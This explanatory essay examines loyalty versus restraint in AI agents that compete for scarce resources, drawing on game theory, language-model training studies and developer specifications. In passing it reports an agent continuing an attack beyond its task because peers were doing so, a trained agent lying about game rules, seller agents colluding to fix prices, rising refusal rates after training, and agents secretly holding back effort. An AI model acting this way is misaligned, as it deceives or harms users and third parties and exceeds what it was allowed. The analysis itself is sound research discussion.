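Difference rewards usually handle crowds better, because they compare the whole group's welfare with and without an agent's action. They can still fail when the damage has already happened. Suppose a reserve holds 1,000 units, and each of 1,000 agents would gain 1 by taking a unit. If at least 500 units remain, the reserve recovers, which is worth another 2,000 to the group. Once 501 units are gone, the reserve won't recover whatever the next agent does, so that agent's difference reward favors taking a unit.

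| Agents that take a unit | Total welfare | Difference reward of the last one to take |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| 501 | 501 | −1,999 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

When 500 agents have each taken a unit, the next agent has an overwhelming reason not to take one. But once all 1,000 have taken one, an agent that returns its unit lowers the total by only 1. The guarantee covers only one agent's change at a time, so agents can get stuck in an outcome that they could improve only by changing together.

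An agent in a real attack gave a cruder version of this excuse, without calculating whether its own part made the attack worse. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agent recognised that the attack went beyond its task but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

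In 2018 Tom Everitt and colleagues listed measuring harm among several agents as an open problem. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent Universal Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the charging scheme by Ng and colleagues, describes market mechanisms as only a partial answer. Changing the agents' objectives is also only a partial answer, because someone has to know how many agents are present and how their effects combine.

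### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models begin with some cooperative habits, but training can remove them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models to play games in which selfish choices lower the players' combined payoff. In one game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and neither knows at first which value applies to it. The players exchange messages, then each requests a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

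The players do best if all the coins go to whichever player values them more, averaging 50 each over many rounds. If both always ask for everything, they average 27.5 each. When the researchers rewarded each player for its own score, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up asking for everything.

| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfishly trained agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
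| Two agents trained on the sum of both scores | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-trained agent with a selfish agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two agents trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with a selfish agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent with a sum-trained agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training an agent to maximize the sum of both players' rewards works almost perfectly when both agents are trained this way, but a selfish partner badly exploits a cooperative one. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to sell a considerate agent, because its users would lose out whenever they met someone with a selfish agent.

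Advantage Alignment, the method that Piche and colleagues adapted, reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent's recent results were better than expected and discourages them when the results were worse. The agent learns to cooperate with a fair partner, retaliate against a greedy one and resume cooperating if the greedy partner changes its behavior. When the researchers trained a selfish agent against it, the selfish agent learned to cooperate. But a selfish agent trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock in the rock-paper-scissors hand that decided which player valued the coins more.

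The method isn't yet dependable. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a model from another family failed. The trained agents also modestly exploit unconditional cooperators, which shows that the method teaches reciprocity more than concern for others. Reciprocity protects people who can reward an agent's restraint or punish its greed. The four patients in the treatment fund may never interact with A's agent, so they have no way to do either.

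### Training language models to weigh third parties

Training an agent on broader traits could also lead it to consider people it never interacts with. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with invented conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. They rewarded the model for fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. They chose these traits partly because they thought good behaviour should take account of effects on other people as well as the user's immediate satisfaction.

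This model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness in the same conversations instead, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked. The improvement therefore seems to have come more from the rewards than from the subject matter of the conversations.

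This is the most promising evidence that training can make a model broadly considerate, but it is indirect. The evaluations mostly cover deception, cheating on tasks, safety and health advice, so they don't establish whether the model would leave a scarce appointment for someone who needs it more.

The training also made the model more cautious. It refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 per cent, and 23.9 per cent of requests in the evaluations, up from 13.2 per cent. It still did better than the original model on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases that neither model refused, so refusals don't explain the whole improvement.

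To protect third parties, the training must also keep working when the agent takes instructions from a principal who doesn't care about them. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested something similar by telling the models to behave like a bad medical adviser. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.25, and the specially trained model's fell by 0.12. The special training reduced the effect of the harmful instructions but didn't eliminate it.

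Developers can also write concern for others into the guidance they train models on. In guidance for its Claude models, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Anthropic also tells Claude to weigh harms against benefits and not to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. The comparison suits a single dangerous act better than harm that many agents cause together, since a thousand builders can each follow the code and still use up the town's water.

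It is hard to tell how much weight trained models give to third parties. *Social Priors* (2026) had models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks that would help different parties, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued helping each party. The original model valued helping its user 1.57 more than helping a third party. On the scale such estimates normally use, it would choose the user's task about 83 per cent of the time. The gap was only 0.15 in a version given further, antisocial training, but that version valued every kind of task less than the original. A small gap can therefore mean that a model cares little about anyone. The choices also differ from the treatment fund's problem, because the models were choosing whom to help, not whether to help one party at another's expense.

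An agent's actions are better evidence of its concern for others than its stated preferences. *HarvestBench* (2026) tells a model that an animal is in its path and what it would have to give up to avoid it, then records whether the model does so. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. For practical tasks, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly checked language-model agents for side effects after training. In its training experiments, no version of the model learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was unclear, so a message could go to the wrong person.

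A trade-off test like the one for animals could measure an agent's concern for people. The agent would choose between a small loss for its principal and a larger loss for a stranger, with the stranger's loss increasing until the agent accepted the loss for its principal. If an agent accepts a loss of 1 for its principal only when this spares strangers a loss of at least 5, it gives strangers' interests about a fifth of the weight it gives its principal's. That is too little to make A's agent step aside for the four other patients.

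## Whether an AI assistant should hold back for the sake of others

Even if designers could train patient A's agent to give the other four patients any weight they liked, they would still have to decide how much. A loyal agent presses A's claim as hard as it honestly can, while a restrained one asks for less, or doesn't ask at all, when it thinks others would gain more. Doctors have argued over much the same choice for half a century.

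### The case for loyalty

People tell an advocate their weaknesses because they expect the advocate to use what they say to help them. If A suspects that the agent might drop the claim for a stranger's sake, A has a reason to hide any good news about their health, or to switch to an agent that never holds back. Restraint can also favor the insurer. Few patients appeal Medicare Advantage denials, although most appeals succeed, so an assistant that talked patients out of appealing would often leave a mistaken denial in place.

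When an agent is loyal to one party, it also leaves comparing the claims to someone who can see them all. A lawyer doesn't have to argue the opponent's case, because the judge hears both sides. Similarly, the treatment fund can compare five patients' files, while A's agent has only one. If the fund ranks claims by benefit per unit, A's agent can claim honestly and let the fund make the best choice. Korinek and Balwit also expect that social alignment will generally need intervention from outside the AI system, through norms, laws, markets and technical design.

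An agent that doesn't know about rival claims can do harm by holding back. Suppose the fund would grant A's claim for a benefit of 8, and the 40 units would go unused if nobody else needed them. Holding back yields a benefit of 20 if the four other patients exist and nothing if they don't. Restraint therefore lowers the expected total if the agent thinks the chance that they exist is below 40 per cent. Gerrit Großmann, a computer scientist, points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted, and he thinks we should judge an AI system's alignment the same way.

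Finally, an agent that secretly holds back deceives the user. If it writes a weak appeal and the fund rejects it, A will think that the fund rejected the full case and won't look for another advocate. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that tells A about the other four patients and asks what to do.

### The case for restraint

The four patients go without treatment even if A's agent was only doing its job. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum argued in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that a professional role doesn't by itself justify harming people in ways that would otherwise be wrong. The usual defence of one-sided advocacy is that the whole system produces good results, which works only if the system does produce them. A fund that ranks patients by stated benefit will give an honest, loyal agent all 40 units for a benefit of 8, and a restaurant's booking page doesn't compare claims at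 all.

A developer's position also differs from a lawyer's because the developer's rule applies to every user at once. Suppose an assistant holds five tables for each of 1,000 users on a Saturday night. The users need only 1,000 tables, so the other 4,000 stand empty until the assistant cancels. No single user could foresee this, but the developer could, since it wrote the rule and knows roughly how many people use the product. Ignorance is therefore a much weaker excuse for the developer than for a single agent.

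The same reach is also a reason for caution. A developer that softened users' medical claims would be deciding for millions of people how much their treatment matters, and if it also sold software to insurers, users might well wonder whose interests the restraint served. A rule against holding spare tables would be much easier to justify, because the user gives up very little.

### The doctor as advocate or steward

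In 1975 Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, published "Protecting the Medical Commons: Who Is Responsible?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He compared health care to Hardin's shared pasture. Each patient and doctor gains by drawing on the common supply of money, beds and staff, even when this leaves less for treatments that would do more good. Some of the treatments that used this supply helped the patient, and others had no proven value. Hiatt wanted the wider public to help set priorities, rather than leaving doctors to settle the conflict alone.

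Norman Levinsky gave the classic defence of the advocate in the same journal in 1984. He held that doctors must do everything they believe may benefit each patient, without regard to cost, and compared them to lawyers defending a client. He accepted that society could decide to limit treatment, but thought it should do so openly instead of leaving doctors to ration care in the consulting room.

The philosopher Norman Daniels added in 1986 that the answer depends on where the savings go. A British doctor working within a fixed budget could tell a patient that the money would treat someone with a greater need, but an American doctor usually couldn't, because the insurer might keep it. An AI assistant faces the same difference. If A gives up 40 units, four patients get treatment, but dropping a valid claim on a commercial insurer may not help any patient.

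Doctors mostly side with Levinsky. Jon Tilburt and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 US doctors in 2012, and 78 per cent agreed that they should be devoted solely to their own patients' best interests, even if that was expensive. 85 per cent opposed denying patients beneficial but costly services so that the resources could go to others who needed them more. But 79 per cent accepted guidelines that discourage care with only marginal benefits. The American College of Physicians' 2012 ethics manual similarly asks doctors for "parsimonious" care, meaning the most efficient way to diagnose and treat each patient.

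That compromise suits AI assistants fairly well. An agent can avoid waste without knowing anything about rival claims, for example by booking only one table or by not filing the same appeal 20 times. The case for full stewardship is weaker for an assistant than for a doctor. A doctor often controls the bed or the prescription and may know several patients who need it, while A's agent can only ask. Stewardship is a more natural duty for an AI system that the fund itself uses to choose among patients.

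### What one agent's restraint achieves

People often object that restraint is useless because others will take whatever one agent leaves. The shared-server model described earlier, in which a unit of capacity is worth 20 minus total use, provides a test of this. In that model, each of four selfish agents takes 4 units and earns 16.

Suppose one agent cuts its use by d and sticks to that. The server speeds up, so the others use more. With n users, each of the others ends up using another d/n. Together they offset (n − 1)d/n of the cut, so total use falls by only d/n. With four users, the others offset three quarters of the cut. If one agent cuts back from 4 units to 2, the other three each go from 4 to 4.5, and total use falls from 16 to 15.5.

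Even so, the total benefit rises from 64 to 69.75. The agent that holds back loses 7, while the other three gain 12.75 between them. If the other three hadn't responded, the total would have been 84.

One developer's policy may govern several of the agents. If it governs k of them, only the other n − k can respond, and the share of the saving that lasts is 1/(n − k + 1). The table shows what happens when every agent under the policy takes 2.5 units, the amount that would be best for the group if all four agents took it.

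| Agents under the policy | Share of saving that lasts | Each restrained agent earns | Each other agent earns | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 25% | 10.9 | 19.1 | 68.4 |
| 2 | 33% | 12.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 50% | 15.6 | 39.1 | 85.9 |
| 4 | 100% | 25 | – | 100 |

The total rises with every agent that joins, but until the policy covers all four agents, the users of those that have joined earn less than the 16 they would have earned without it. The last agent outside the policy gains the most. A developer that adopted this rule alone would give its customers a reason to leave.

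A developer that cared only about its own users might choose differently. If it controls three of the four agents and the fourth adjusts to its policy, its users do best by taking 3.3 units each instead of 4, which raises their earnings from 16 to 16.7 each. If it controls only two, its users do best by taking 5 units each, because the other two respond by taking less. The total benefit then falls from 64 to 56. In this model, a developer loyal only to its users cuts back only when it controls more than half of the agents.

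The share of users a policy covers matters even more in a large pool. With 100 users, a policy that governs 50 of them preserves only 2 per cent of what they give up, and one that governs 90 preserves 9 per cent. The argument that a developer acts for millions at once is therefore weaker if millions of other agents are free to respond. A limit set by the server's owner would apply to all of them.

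Restraint looks useless in the model because the model assumes that everyone else notices the spare capacity and can use more. But a patient who needs one appointment won't take a second just because one is free. In the treatment fund, the purpose of A's restraint is to let other patients use the 40 units A leaves, which give them a benefit of 20. The objection that restraint is useless is therefore strongest for crowded servers and roads, and weakest for beds and treatments.

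### What delegation games prove about loyalty

In a delegation game, each person, called a principal, hands every decision to their own agent, and the agents interact. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood separate how well each agent serves its principal from how well the agents work together. They measure welfare as the average of the principals' payoffs.

Even when every agent is perfectly loyal and perfectly competent, the only equilibrium can lose almost all the welfare at stake. Suppose two principals get 100 each if both agents hold back and 1 each if neither does. An agent that grabs while the other holds back gets 101 for its principal and leaves the other principal with 0. Grabbing is better whatever the other agent does, so both principals end up with 1.

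Sourbut and colleagues also prove that giving the agents nearly identical goals doesn't guarantee a good result. The economist Kaushik Basu published a similar game in 1994. Two players each name a number from 2 to 100. If they name the same number, they both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Both players want high numbers, but each gains by going just below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

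If the agents cooperate perfectly, no principal can gain without another losing, but the total benefit may still fall short of the highest possible. Whether it does also depends on how much weight each principal gets. For example, A's agent might count A's benefits at three times their true size. It would still be perfectly loyal, because it would rank every option as A does. But if the agents agreed to maximise the sum of benefits as each measured them, A's 8 would count as 24 and outweigh the other patients' 20.

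Sourbut and colleagues give an upper bound on how much welfare the principals can lose. The bound adds one term for disloyal agents, one for failures of cooperation and one for unequal weights. When all three are zero, the principals get the highest total welfare available.

These proofs refute the idea that loyalty is enough, but they don't show that an assistant should hold back. The measure of cooperation counts what the agents achieve, whether through norms, promises or institutions. If the two agents in the first game could sign a binding contract, both principals would get 100, even though neither agent cares about the other's principal. The model also gives each principal exactly one agent, so it leaves out bystanders who have none.

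### What developers tell their models about third parties

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from them. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should act for its principals while still caring about the wellbeing of everyone else it deals with. In a negotiation, this means being honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. By that standard, A's agent could ask for all 40 units but couldn't claim a benefit of 25 when the real benefit was 8.

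Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh how severe a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether Claude would be its direct cause, so some honest requests could still be too harmful to help with. When Claude declines part of a task, it should say so instead of secretly holding back and passing off a weaker effort as its best. The constitution also notes that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, and it recommends treating a response as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. That advice is mainly for requests that might be dangerous, but it applies equally well when many people rush to book appointments.

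OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm covers the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care, another of the values, covers the circumstances of the people affected.

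The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out a less visible change. A principle about controlling and communicating side effects has moved from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it changes little in practice.

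The change probably matters more for restaurant tables than for the treatment fund. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects among the ways to limit damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* applies the same idea to details the user left open. Reserving every table in town in order to use one is a side effect in this sense. The four patients' loss fits neither description well, because it follows directly from what A asked for.

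The revised Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what a person "really" wants or what society should choose. The model should instead raise consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. A's agent might therefore mention the four other patients and then do as A says.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, but the two approaches seem to lead to similar behaviour for an ordinary claim on a scarce resource. Both favour an assistant that openly argues for its user over one that secretly holds back for the sake of others. They would differ more if A insisted on a claim that seriously harmed others, because Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement in such cases. Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals,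 and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### A fair process for rival claims

In *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI systems should follow principles that come from a fair process, so that people with different values could accept them. They argue that it isn't enough for a system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither justifies the system's conduct to the people it affects.

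On this view, the other four patients in the treatment fund have no right to win, but they can demand a rule that they could have accepted before anyone knew who would need the 40 units. Such a rule might well give every patient a loyal advocate, as long as the fund checked the facts and ranked claims by a published standard. Allowing loyal advocates would be harder to defend if only A could afford an agent.

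*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Keeling et al., 2024) had already described an assistant as misaligned if it favours either its user or society too much at the other's expense. A's agent could therefore go wrong by claiming the units or by giving them up.

Großmann finds a fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining the right process. That is true, but the move still helps because people who disagree about a decision can often agree on how to make it. The more practical difficulty is that many shared resources have no such process. A public consultation on restaurant bookings, for example, is unlikely.

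LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also treats alignment as a matter of governance. A system can have a well-specified goal and be completely transparent, yet serve one group while harming another. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed for it, and wants institutions that let the affected people contest the answer. A right to appeal the fund's decision might help the four patients more than having A's agent give their interests a small weight.

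### Whether alignment carries over from agents to groups

Großmann's main argument about groups is that alignment doesn't generally "compose": a group of aligned systems needn't be aligned as a whole. If a developer tests a model by itself and treats the result as a reason to deploy it, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other systems. If the group then needs its own test, the first test didn't guarantee this. A group that passes will in turn deal with customers, institutions and other groups, which raises the same question again. For example, the sellers' agents that fixed prices in Anthropic's experiment cooperated very well with each other, at their customers' expense.

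The more relevant evidence he cites includes a study by Shen and colleagues (2026), who built teams from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) counted an agent as aligned if it kept to its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population to the opposite view. That study is less relevant because a group can depart from its members' initial opinions without harming anyone.

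Großmann answers several objections. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects pass through people and institutions. He agrees, but replies that institutions also change under pressure, which can create new risks. The curl project's experience fits both views, since its maintainers adapted to the flood of reports, but partly by giving up some security. Another objection is that alignment is only supposed to prevent catastrophes. Großmann replies that nobody can identify in advance which small changes will grow into catastrophes. This reply is less convincing, because a developer can guard against the catastrophes it foresees without foreseeing all of them.

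In the delegation games, agents loyal to their own principals also serve the group well when they cooperate fully and give the principals the right weights. Großmann is right that testing agents one by one can't establish this, but the failure isn't inevitable, because contracts, institutions and shared standards can sometimes bring about those conditions.

His recommendations don't require A's agent to abandon A either. He wants the people who deploy agents to remain identifiable and accountable, and developers and institutions to work together directly when agents begin to overwhelm a public system. A developer that saw thousands of its agents filing claims with one treatment fund could warn the fund before the money ran out, which no single patient's agent could do.
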